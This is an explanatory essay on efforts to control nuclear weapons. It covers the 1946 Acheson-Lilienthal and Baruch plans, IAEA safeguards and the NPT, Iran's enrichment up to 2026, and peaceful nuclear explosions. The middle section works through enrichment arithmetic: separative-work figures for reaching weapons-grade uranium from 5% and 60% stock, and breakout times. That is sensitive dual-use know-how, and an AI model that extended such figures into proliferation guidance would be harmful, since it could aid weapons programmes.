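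The consultants first considered banning the bomb and sending inspectors to check compliance. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains that they gave up this plan because developing atomic energy for peace and developing it for bombs are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If a country could run its own enrichment plants and promise to use them only for peaceful purposes, an inspector would have to work out what the country intended to do with the product.

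They also thought inspection would be unmanageable. By one estimate, a single gaseous diffusion enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Good scientists would not want such a job. An agency that did no research would also fall behind, because its inspectors would not know how to look for a factory that used a principle new to them.

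But the consultants were most concerned about rivalry. A country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme, and inspectors who constantly questioned each government's good faith would probably make the suspicion worse. The consultants therefore saw inspection as essential but hopeless as the only safeguard.

### Dangerous and safe activities

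The consultants were more hopeful about the raw material. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and control would be far harder if clay or iron could fuel a bomb. Thorium, another heavy metal, can yield bomb material only with the help of uranium. Rich deposits of both seemed to occur only in special geological conditions. Uranium was therefore a chokepoint, and the problem had what the report calls "definable boundaries".

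The physics behind this has held up well. The consultants did not expect anyone to fuse light nuclei on earth in the foreseeable future. The United States exploded a fusion device in 1952, but it needed a fission bomb to set it off, so uranium remained indispensable. The geological assumptions were less reliable. Wu (1972) notes in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946.

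The report calls an activity dangerous if it helps to solve one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning it into a weapon. This definition covers uranium mines, enrichment plants, reactors that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would have a monopoly on all of them. It would do the weapons research itself so that it could recognise new dangers.

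Under international ownership, inspectors would not have to judge anyone's intentions. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its owner said the ore was for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls such a mine a "red light". This is an unusually direct answer to the problem of telling harmful uses from legitimate ones, because outsiders can often see an unauthorized mine.

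Countries and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, with some supervision, operate power stations on specially treated fuel. These uses seemed valuable enough to make the bargain attractive. The consultants quote a panel of scientists who thought atomic energy would probably matter more as a research tool than as a source of electricity.

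However, the safe power stations would depend on dangerous plants for their fuel. Barnard and colleagues estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so the Authority would generate about half of all atomic power. They also wanted the Authority's plants and stockpiles spread among countries, so that no country would have a decisive lead if the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil.

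### Denaturing

Denaturing was supposed to make nuclear fuel safe. Manufacturers denature alcohol by adding something that makes it undrinkable but leaves it fit to burn. Denaturing nuclear fuel means mixing in an isotope that makes it unfit for bombs but still usable in reactors. If this worked, much of the hazard of fission could be separated from its peaceful use after all.

The isotopes for denaturing uranium and plutonium were still secret in 1946. The natural choices are uranium-238 for uranium-235 and plutonium-240 for plutonium-239. Plutonium-240 constantly emits neutrons, which can start the chain reaction before the bomb has fully compressed the plutonium. The bomb then blows apart early, with a much smaller explosion.

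The consultants believed that denatured fuel would work in reactors with no essential loss of effectiveness. They thought a government that seized the fuel from one power station might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. They warned that better bomb designs might one day use denatured material, but expected such designs to require a major scientific effort.

Public discussion overstated the safety of denaturing, so General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project and sat on Acheson's committee, convened twelve of the project's scientists, including Oppenheimer. Their statement of 9 April appeared in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release that shares the report's popular name. They said that removing the denaturant would require plants of the same general type as Oak Ridge, though smaller, and that building them and processing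 enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A country that already had such plants might need only some months. For some materials, denaturing would make bombs much weaker without ruling them out. The scientists still expected denaturing to help, but only as part of the larger plan.

In 1972 Wu described denaturing as still undemonstrated in practice, but it has since become routine for uranium. The IAEA classes uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 as low-enriched and does not consider it directly usable in a bomb, and most nuclear power stations run on fuel well below that level. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. But a country with an enrichment plant can reverse the dilution. Reactors also turn uranium-238 into plutonium, so a power station that runs on denatured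 uranium produces a second bomb material.

Plutonium has proved hard to make unusable in bombs. Fuel that stays in a reactor for a long time builds up plutonium-240, which is so difficult to separate from plutonium-239 that no country is known to do it on a large scale, but bomb makers do not need to separate them. In 1977 the United States disclosed that it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. It has not published the exact composition, and some engineers doubt that the material was much like plutonium from a modern power station. American weapons experts nevertheless hold that almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes can be used in a bomb, and the IAEA's rules exempt only plutonium that is mostly plutonium-238, which gives off a great deal of heat.

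### The Baruch Plan

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch brought in bankers and a mining engineer as advisers. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's consultants declined to stay on under Baruch, partly to remain free to criticise.

Baruch's speech to the UN commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international Authority and its control of dangerous plants. It replaced ownership of mines with a vaguer "dominion", after mining executives had objected and the engineer had doubted that anyone could manage all the world's uranium. Baruch also played down denaturing, saying that the public seemed to have overestimated it.

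Baruch's largest change was to propose fixed penalties, free from any veto, for violations such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could otherwise veto such a penalty. The argument was that "the bomb does not wait upon debate", since a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

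Wu reports that Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues unanimously opposed this. They conceded their own plan was only a warning device, but thought absolute security was impossible. Their argument seems the better one, because the ultimate penalty for a great power was war, and other countries would decide for themselves whether to fight, whatever the voting rules. The United States had itself insisted on the veto when it helped to write the Charter, because it would not let others send American troops into battle.

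The order of steps caused as much trouble as the veto. Lilienthal's group had wanted to leave the timetable to the negotiations, but Acheson's committee insisted on a section about stages. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser on the committee, argued that the United States had sent most of its army home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large forces. The report let the government decide when to stop making bombs. Baruch said, without giving a date, that the United States would stop and dispose of its stock once an adequate system of control was working effectively and punishments were in place.

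Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet proposal on 19 June. It reversed the order.

| | Consultants, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | The Authority owns or leases them | The Authority has "dominion", with details to vary | Countries keep them |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority runs them and owns the product | Countries keep them |
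| American bombs | Production ends at some later stage | Production ends and stocks go once controls work | All countries destroy their stocks within three months of a treaty |
| Violations | Other countries get a warning | Fixed penalties, with no veto | National laws punish violators, and the veto stays |

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign geologists and engineers while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's proposal would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone had agreed how to check that others were not building them.

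The Soviet proposal also did little about the overlap between civil and military uses. In 1947 Soviet delegates wanted the commission's report to call for destroying atomic weapons, but did not say what should happen to the uranium and plutonium inside them. The American delegate replied that this material was the real issue. It would make good reactor fuel, so neither side wanted to destroy it, but whoever held it could put it back into bombs.

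### How the talks ended

On 31 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American plan. Baruch then resigned. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of an official history of the Manhattan Project, the plan had no real chance of being adopted by early 1947, though delegates kept debating it.

The Soviet side made some concessions. It accepted periodic inspection of declared plants, and in 1947 it suggested that the control body could take some decisions by majority vote. But it opposed stationing inspectors permanently in any country, and its proposals contained little about secret plants. Wu thinks the Americans could have explored the offer of majority voting, because it might have moved the argument away from the Security Council veto.

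In May 1948 the commission reported that it had reached an impasse. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, but could not make the Soviet Union accept it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and in November the Assembly agreed to suspend the commission's work.

### Why they failed

Each side had specific reasons to refuse the other's terms, so mistrust, which many accounts blame, does not explain much by itself. There was still plenty of mistrust. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in early 1946, and the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific less than a month after Baruch's speech.

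One was the Soviet bomb programme. Joseph Stalin had made it an urgent priority in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, six days before the vote. Accepting the plan would have meant giving up that work while the Americans kept what they had learned from building and using the bomb. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think agreement was possible or even desirable. Better American terms might therefore have made little difference.

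Soviet secrecy was also an obstacle. After the war the government hid its economic weakness as carefully as its police system, and the plan would have let outsiders survey the country for uranium. John McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, even hoped that this might open up Soviet society, though Acheson discouraged the idea. Dropping the veto clause would probably not have saved the plan, because Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Moscow could also expect to lose most votes in any body run by the United Nations. American secrecy was a lesser obstacle, but in July 1946 Congress barred the government from sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards were working.

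The last explanation, for which there is good evidence, is that the United States wanted to keep its lead. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Officials disagreed about how long the lead would last. At a government meeting in 1945, some cited an earlier estimate by Bush and a colleague that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, while Groves thought 20 was more likely. Anyone who accepted Groves's estimate would have thought the United States had time to wait for better terms, but Bush's turned out to be much closer. Still, the United States offered to disarm once controls were working, which is different from refusing to disarm, and the talks never got far enough to test that offer.

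The Soviet nuclear programme and Soviet secrecy were probably the main causes of the plan's failure, because they would have obstructed the consultants' original plan as well as Baruch's version. The American conditions made the Soviet refusal easier to defend.

Some officials had wanted a different approach. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, proposed that the United States bring the Soviet Union into atomic development early, before suspicion hardened. Truman instead consulted Britain and Canada first, and one historian thinks this looked like a conspiracy to the Soviets. Stimson's approach might have improved relations, but Stalin's crash programme had already begun by then.

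## Nuclear fission since 1953: promises, inspections and limits on supply

By 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the bomb, and nobody expected them to hand their nuclear plants to an international owner. Governments instead built a looser system in which countries keep their own plants and promise not to make weapons, inspectors check their nuclear material, and exporters withhold the most sensitive equipment. The system relies heavily on inspecting national plants, an approach that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected in 1946 as inadequate on its own.

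### Atoms for Peace and the treaty

In a UN speech in December 1953, soon known as "Atoms for Peace", President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would pass it on for use in medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 and became best known for inspections. It never handled much uranium, because the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply friendly countries directly. Both also trained foreign scientists and exported research reactors, and by the 1960s some of the American reactors ran on fuel pure enough for a bomb.

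The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, extended the exchange to most of the world. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Article I bars these five from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other countries make them. Every other member promises in Article II not to acquire them, and agrees in Article III to let the IAEA check all its peaceful nuclear material.

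In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to sharing equipment and knowledge. Article V promised the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which no country carries out today. Article VI obliges all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline.

Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, which is the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. Most members think it gives them a right to do both, as long as the purpose is peaceful and inspectors can check. American governments have often denied that it includes a right to enrich. On the majority's reading, a member can build a plant able to make bomb material without breaking the treaty, then leave under Article X with three months' notice.

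### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A government declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant, then inspectors check that the building matches the design. The original rule required governments to submit the design about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A later version, modified Code 3.1, requires it as soon as a government decides to build, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran.

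Each plant then keeps accounts, and inspectors compare them with what they can count, weigh and sample:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Accounting for nuclear material is fairly easy at a power station, because the fuel comes in large numbered assemblies. It is much harder at plants that handle liquids and powders. Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, adds 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 590 kg at the end. The accounts are 10 kg short, which is more than the Nagasaki bomb contained. But if the plant can measure its throughput only to within 1%, the error could be as large as 80 kg, so the shortage may be only a measurement error.

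Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. If the seal on a container is intact, they don't have to measure the contents again. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If this continuity is lost, inspectors have to measure everything again, and they may never find out what happened in the meantime.

The IAEA sets its targets by the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The figures allow for some waste in manufacture, but Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of an American environmental group argued in 1995 that they were still several times too high, because a skilled designer can build a bomb with much less.

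The deadlines for detecting a loss roughly follow the time a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. Inspectors aim to notice within a month if a significant quantity of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium disappears. They allow three months if the material is still inside used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

The IAEA can report a violation but has no means of stopping one. Its board of 35 governments can find a country in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto. In 1992 IAEA scientists worked out from samples that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea nevertheless went on obstructing inspectors, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

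### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Accounting can reveal only the loss of recorded material. Throughout the 1980s Iraq, an NPT member, let inspectors check its declared fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while scientists in other buildings on the same site worked secretly on enrichment. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found electromagnetic separators of the kind used at wartime Oak Ridge. The consultants of 1946 had worried that inspectors would overlook a factory based on a new principle, but in Iraq inspectors had overlooked work on a method that most experts considered obsolete.

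After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared research-reactor fuel and make a single bomb within months, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it also declare uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic particles of enriched uranium. More than 140 countries apply the protocol, but it is voluntary, so a country hiding nuclear work can refuse it.

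### How close reactor fuel is to bomb material

Most enrichment plants now use centrifuges. Operators turn uranium into a gas and spin it very fast, so that the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall. One machine separates the isotopes only slightly, so the gas has to pass through a long series of them. The plant produces a small stream of enriched uranium and a much larger stream of depleted uranium, called tails.

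Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). They start from a value function, in which x is the share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what goes in:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed. Because no uranium-235 disappears, F = P(x_P − x_W)/(x_F − x_W), and W = F − P.

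Producing 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 90% uranium-235, takes 218.2 kg of natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves 217.2 kg of tails at 0.3%. The separative work is the product term plus the tails term minus the feed term, or about 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 = 193 SWU.

The next table shows how much of that work is already done if the operators pause on the way, again with tails at 0.3%.

| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium still in process | Work done | Share of the total |
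|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218.2 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 5% (power reactors) | 19.1 kg | 137 SWU | 71% |
| 20% (limit of low enrichment) | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98% |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 1.0 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

The early steps take most of the effort because there is so much uranium-238 to remove. To reach 5%, the plant has to discard 199 of the 218 kg. Going from 60% to 90% means discarding only another half kilogram.

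This is awkward for a treaty that permits civil enrichment. A large power reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, enriched to around 4.5%, which takes roughly 125,000 SWU to produce. One significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,400 SWU from natural uranium, so a plant that supplies one reactor could make more than 20 significant quantities a year. If the plant started from a stock of 5% fuel, each significant quantity would take about 1,500 SWU, or four to five days of its capacity. The operators would have to rearrange the pipework first, and inspectors would probably notice, but the warning might be short. Limiting the enrichment level does not lengthen the warning much unless the size of the stockpile and the number of centrifuges are also limited.

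### Limits on supply

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, and India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. The test persuaded exporters that such promises were not enough on their own.

Seven nuclear suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 members. Under the guidelines, members agreed to sell nuclear equipment only under safeguards and to be particularly cautious about enrichment and reprocessing plants. Around the same time France, under American pressure, dropped plans to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Since 1992 the group has required safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear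 activities, and its members also control dual-use goods such as special steels and machine tools. In 2008 it exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards. Critics thought, with some justice, that this rewarded a country for staying outside the NPT.

These controls focus on machines because uranium ore turned out to be fairly common. Machines have become harder to control since the 1940s, when diffusion plants were enormous and used as much electricity as a city. A centrifuge plant can fit in an ordinary industrial hall and needs only a small fraction of the power. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor in the enrichment industry, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Export controls made these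 programmes slower and more expensive, but Pakistan and North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

Some exporters set stricter conditions than the NPT. The United States normally requires its consent before a customer enriches or reprocesses material of American origin. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates went further and renounced enrichment and reprocessing on its own territory. Few governments have done the same, since they see little reason to give up something their neighbours may keep. The Emirates insisted on the right to reopen the agreement if another country in the region got better terms.

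Fuel banks are meant to make such a renunciation less risky. A country that relies on imports might worry that its supplier will cut it off for political reasons, so the IAEA has kept a reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019, enough for roughly one full load of a large reactor. Russia keeps another in Siberia. These reserves are sensible and cost little compared with an enrichment plant, but the commercial market was already reliable, and guaranteed fuel will not satisfy a government that wants the option of a bomb.

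### Low-enriched fuel for research reactors

The conversion of research reactors to less enriched fuel is the nuclear industry's closest parallel to the replacement of CFCs. Many of these reactors used uranium enriched to about 90%, because a small core rich in uranium-235 produces the intense neutron beams that scientists want. With uranium enriched to just below 20%, designers have to fit 4.7 times as much uranium into the same space to get the same amount of uranium-235. In 1978 the United States started a programme to develop fuels dense enough for this. More than 100 research reactors and medical-isotope plants around the world have since converted or shut down.

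A bomb made from 20% uranium would need hundreds of kilograms, so the new fuel is of little use to thieves or to a government in Iraq's position in 1990. It does less to stop a country with its own enrichment plant, because 90% of the enrichment work is already done. The reactors usually lose some performance with the new fuel, and engineers are still developing a suitable version for a handful of the most powerful ones, including one at Oak Ridge. The American and British navies still run their submarines on weapons-grade uranium, which lasts the life of the ship.

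### How many countries have the bomb

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Six countries acquired the bomb in the 23 years before the NPT opened for signature in 1968, and four have done so in the 58 years since. One of those four, South Africa, built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

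Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory to Russia by 1996, though Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil and Libya all ended weapons programmes, or serious studies of weapons, before they had a bomb.

This is a much better record than Kennedy feared, but it doesn't prove that the treaty worked. Kennedy was warning about what would happen if governments did nothing. Forecasters at the time also tended to count the countries that could build a bomb and assume that most of them would want one.

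Governments that want the bomb are less likely to join the NPT, so members would look more restrained than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each government's record on other treaties to estimate its general willingness to make such commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

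The study is good evidence that the treaty did more than record existing intentions. It cannot be conclusive, because a government's general liking for treaties is only a rough guide to whether it secretly wants a bomb. The usual datasets also list fewer than 20 countries that seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so a disagreement about how to classify two or three of them can affect the results.

Alliances explain some of the restraint. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built weapons but had American protection. When Washington learned in the 1970s that South Korea was working on a bomb, it threatened the alliance and the financing of a power reactor, and Seoul backed down. But Britain and France were American allies and built bombs anyway. The effects of alliances are also hard to separate from those of the NPT, because the United States pressed its allies to join the treaty.

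Other countries may not have wanted the bomb very much. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, argues that few leaders have the mix of fear and national pride that makes a bomb attractive. That would explain why so many rich countries never seriously tried to build one. But low demand is partly a result of the treaty. A government is less tempted to build a bomb if it can be reasonably sure that its neighbours are not building one, and inspections help to assure it of that.

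The NPT probably had a moderate effect. It probably made little difference to countries that had no interest in weapons or were determined to have them, and mattered most to undecided governments that depended on foreign suppliers or allies.

### Does civil nuclear help spread weapons?

The treaty's critics have long suspected that its promise of peaceful help undermines its purpose. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found support for this in data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civil help makes a bomb cheaper and trains people who can build it. India's use of the Canadian reactor fits this explanation well.

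Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He compared countries with and without nuclear power programmes between 1954 and 2000, and found that those with programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller agrees that a power programme adds technical capacity, but argues that it also attracts attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to discover, and gives foreign suppliers something to cut off. South Korea's reactor loan is an example of that leverage.

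The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, many of which covered research and training, whereas Miller studies power stations. A country can learn a great deal about making plutonium from a research reactor without depending on imported fuel for its electricity. Israel and North Korea both built bombs without a commercial power station. Together, the evidence suggests that selling power reactors and fuel is fairly safe, and that suppliers are right to be most careful with enrichment, reprocessing and the reactors best suited to making plutonium.

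### Iran

Iran has enriched uranium on a large scale while a member of the treaty. In 2006 the IAEA board reported it to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation of undeclared activities, and several rounds of sanctions followed. A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions, and Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. These limits were chosen so that making enough material for one bomb would take about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching to 60%.

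By 13 June 2025, according to the IAEA, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, material that no other NPT member without nuclear weapons has accumulated. At 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Iran also had about 6,000 kg enriched to no more than 5%, which could yield at most about 11 more significant quantities, but producing each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from it would take about 12 times as much work as from the 60% material.

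The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) estimated that Iran could turn part of its stock of 60% enriched uranium into 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a week or less. That is much shorter than the IAEA's one-month target for detecting a loss. Building a usable weapon would take longer.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained traces of nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

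The 2025 strikes also ended most of the inspections. Before the strikes, inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, so the accounting had worked very well for the material Iran declared. Iran suspended cooperation in early July. In September 2025 it agreed with the IAEA on how inspections could resume, but cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a wider war. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the IAEA and Western governments believed most of the 60% uranium had survived the 2025 strikes. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it.

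In June 2026 American and Iranian negotiators reached an interim deal under which Iran would, at a minimum, dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Dilution to 5% would be worthwhile even though Iran could reverse it, because Iran would then have 29% of the work towards weapons-grade uranium left to do, instead of 2%. But the fighting resumed, and on 9 September the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) notes that new sanctions are unlikely, because Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto them.

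Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry blames the non-compliance on the attacks. This is only partly right, because the board made its original finding a day before the first bombs fell, over failures going back to 2019. The loss of access to the enrichment plants did follow the attacks.

In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further strikes. It also worried that information about its programme might leak, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). This concern is hard to dismiss after two bombing campaigns, since a record of where the uranium is would also show where to strike. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that there was no technical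 obstacle to inspections and that the IAEA had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half.

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. IAEA inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began, and they have never seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

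The only Iranian site that inspectors have visited recently is the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%. Bushehr is close to what supporters of fuel banks want, since it produces electricity without an Iranian enrichment plant. The dispute is about Iran's enrichment programme and its stockpile of uranium. Iran refuses to send the stockpile abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, and webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported on 21 November that talks had stalled over the dispute.

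The strikes may have set back Iran's ability to enrich by years, although nobody outside the country can confirm this. But the attackers gave up fairly exact knowledge of where the most dangerous material was. Whether the strikes were worth that loss depends on what has happened since in the tunnels, which inspectors cannot see into.

### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. In spring 2026 diplomats from 130 countries spent four weeks in New York and failed to agree on a final document. The 2015 and 2022 reviews had also ended without one. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Iran was a major reason for the 2026 failure. The United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused to be singled out and objected that the draft no longer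 condemned the attacks on its facilities.

Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who chaired the meeting, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". This may be too gloomy, because the treaty has no expiry date and its obligations and inspections continue without a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the last three conferences broke down over a single regional issue, and argues that the conferences should not focus on such issues.

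Still, many countries without nuclear weapons complain more broadly that the five have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. The world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

A withdrawal from the NPT would do more damage than a missing document. North Korea is the only country that has announced that it was leaving, and in November 2026 Iran's parliament debated whether to leave too, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). If Iran left, its safeguards agreement would lapse, and the IAEA would lose its main legal basis for looking for the missing uranium.

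## Peaceful nuclear explosions: a use that was given up

The device used in a peaceful nuclear explosion is itself a bomb, whereas a power station can only supply the material for one. From the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers exploded such devices underground to dig craters, crack gas-bearing rock and hollow out storage caverns. The last such explosion was in September 1988, and in 1996 governments adopted a treaty that bans them along with weapons tests.

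### What engineers hoped to do

The attraction of peaceful nuclear explosions was cheap energy. In 1964 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the country's nuclear programmes, published projected prices for industry of $350,000 for a 10-kiloton explosive and $600,000 for a 2-megaton one. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons. The larger device gave 200 times the energy for less than twice the price because most of its energy came from fusion, which uses cheap fuel.

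The effect of an underground nuclear explosion depends on its depth and the type of rock. A shallow explosion throws out the rock above it and leaves a crater, which could become a harbour or part of a canal. A deep one vaporises the rock around it and leaves a cavity. The roof usually falls in, creating a tall chimney of broken rock that lets trapped gas or oil flow. In salt, the cavity can stay open and be used for storage. An explosion beside a runaway gas well can squeeze the well shut.

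The American programme, Plowshare, was named after the biblical line about beating swords into ploughshares. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, an official history, lists 27 tests between December 1961 and May 1973. The Soviet programme was much larger. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, counts 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988. The table covers the main uses.

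| Use | American tests | Soviet explosions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digging craters and dams | 6 | 10 | Large craters, but radioactive fallout |
| Getting more gas or oil out of rock | 3 | 21 | Output often rose, with some contamination |
| Storage caverns in salt | 0 | 25 | Several in regular use, others flooded |
| Closing runaway gas wells | 0 | 5 | Four wells closed |
| Mapping deep rock with shock waves | 0 | 39 | Useful data, with three leaks |

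The most spectacular American peaceful nuclear explosion was the Sedan test of July 1962. A 104-kiloton device, buried 194 metres deep in the Nevada desert, left a crater 390 metres wide and nearly 100 metres deep. Engineers hoped to use rows of such explosions to dig a new sea-level canal across Central America. But according to *The Nuclear Testing Program*, fallout forecasts implied that 16,000 square kilometres would have to be evacuated during the work and for several months afterwards. In 1970 a presidential commission advised against basing any decision about the canal on nuclear digging.

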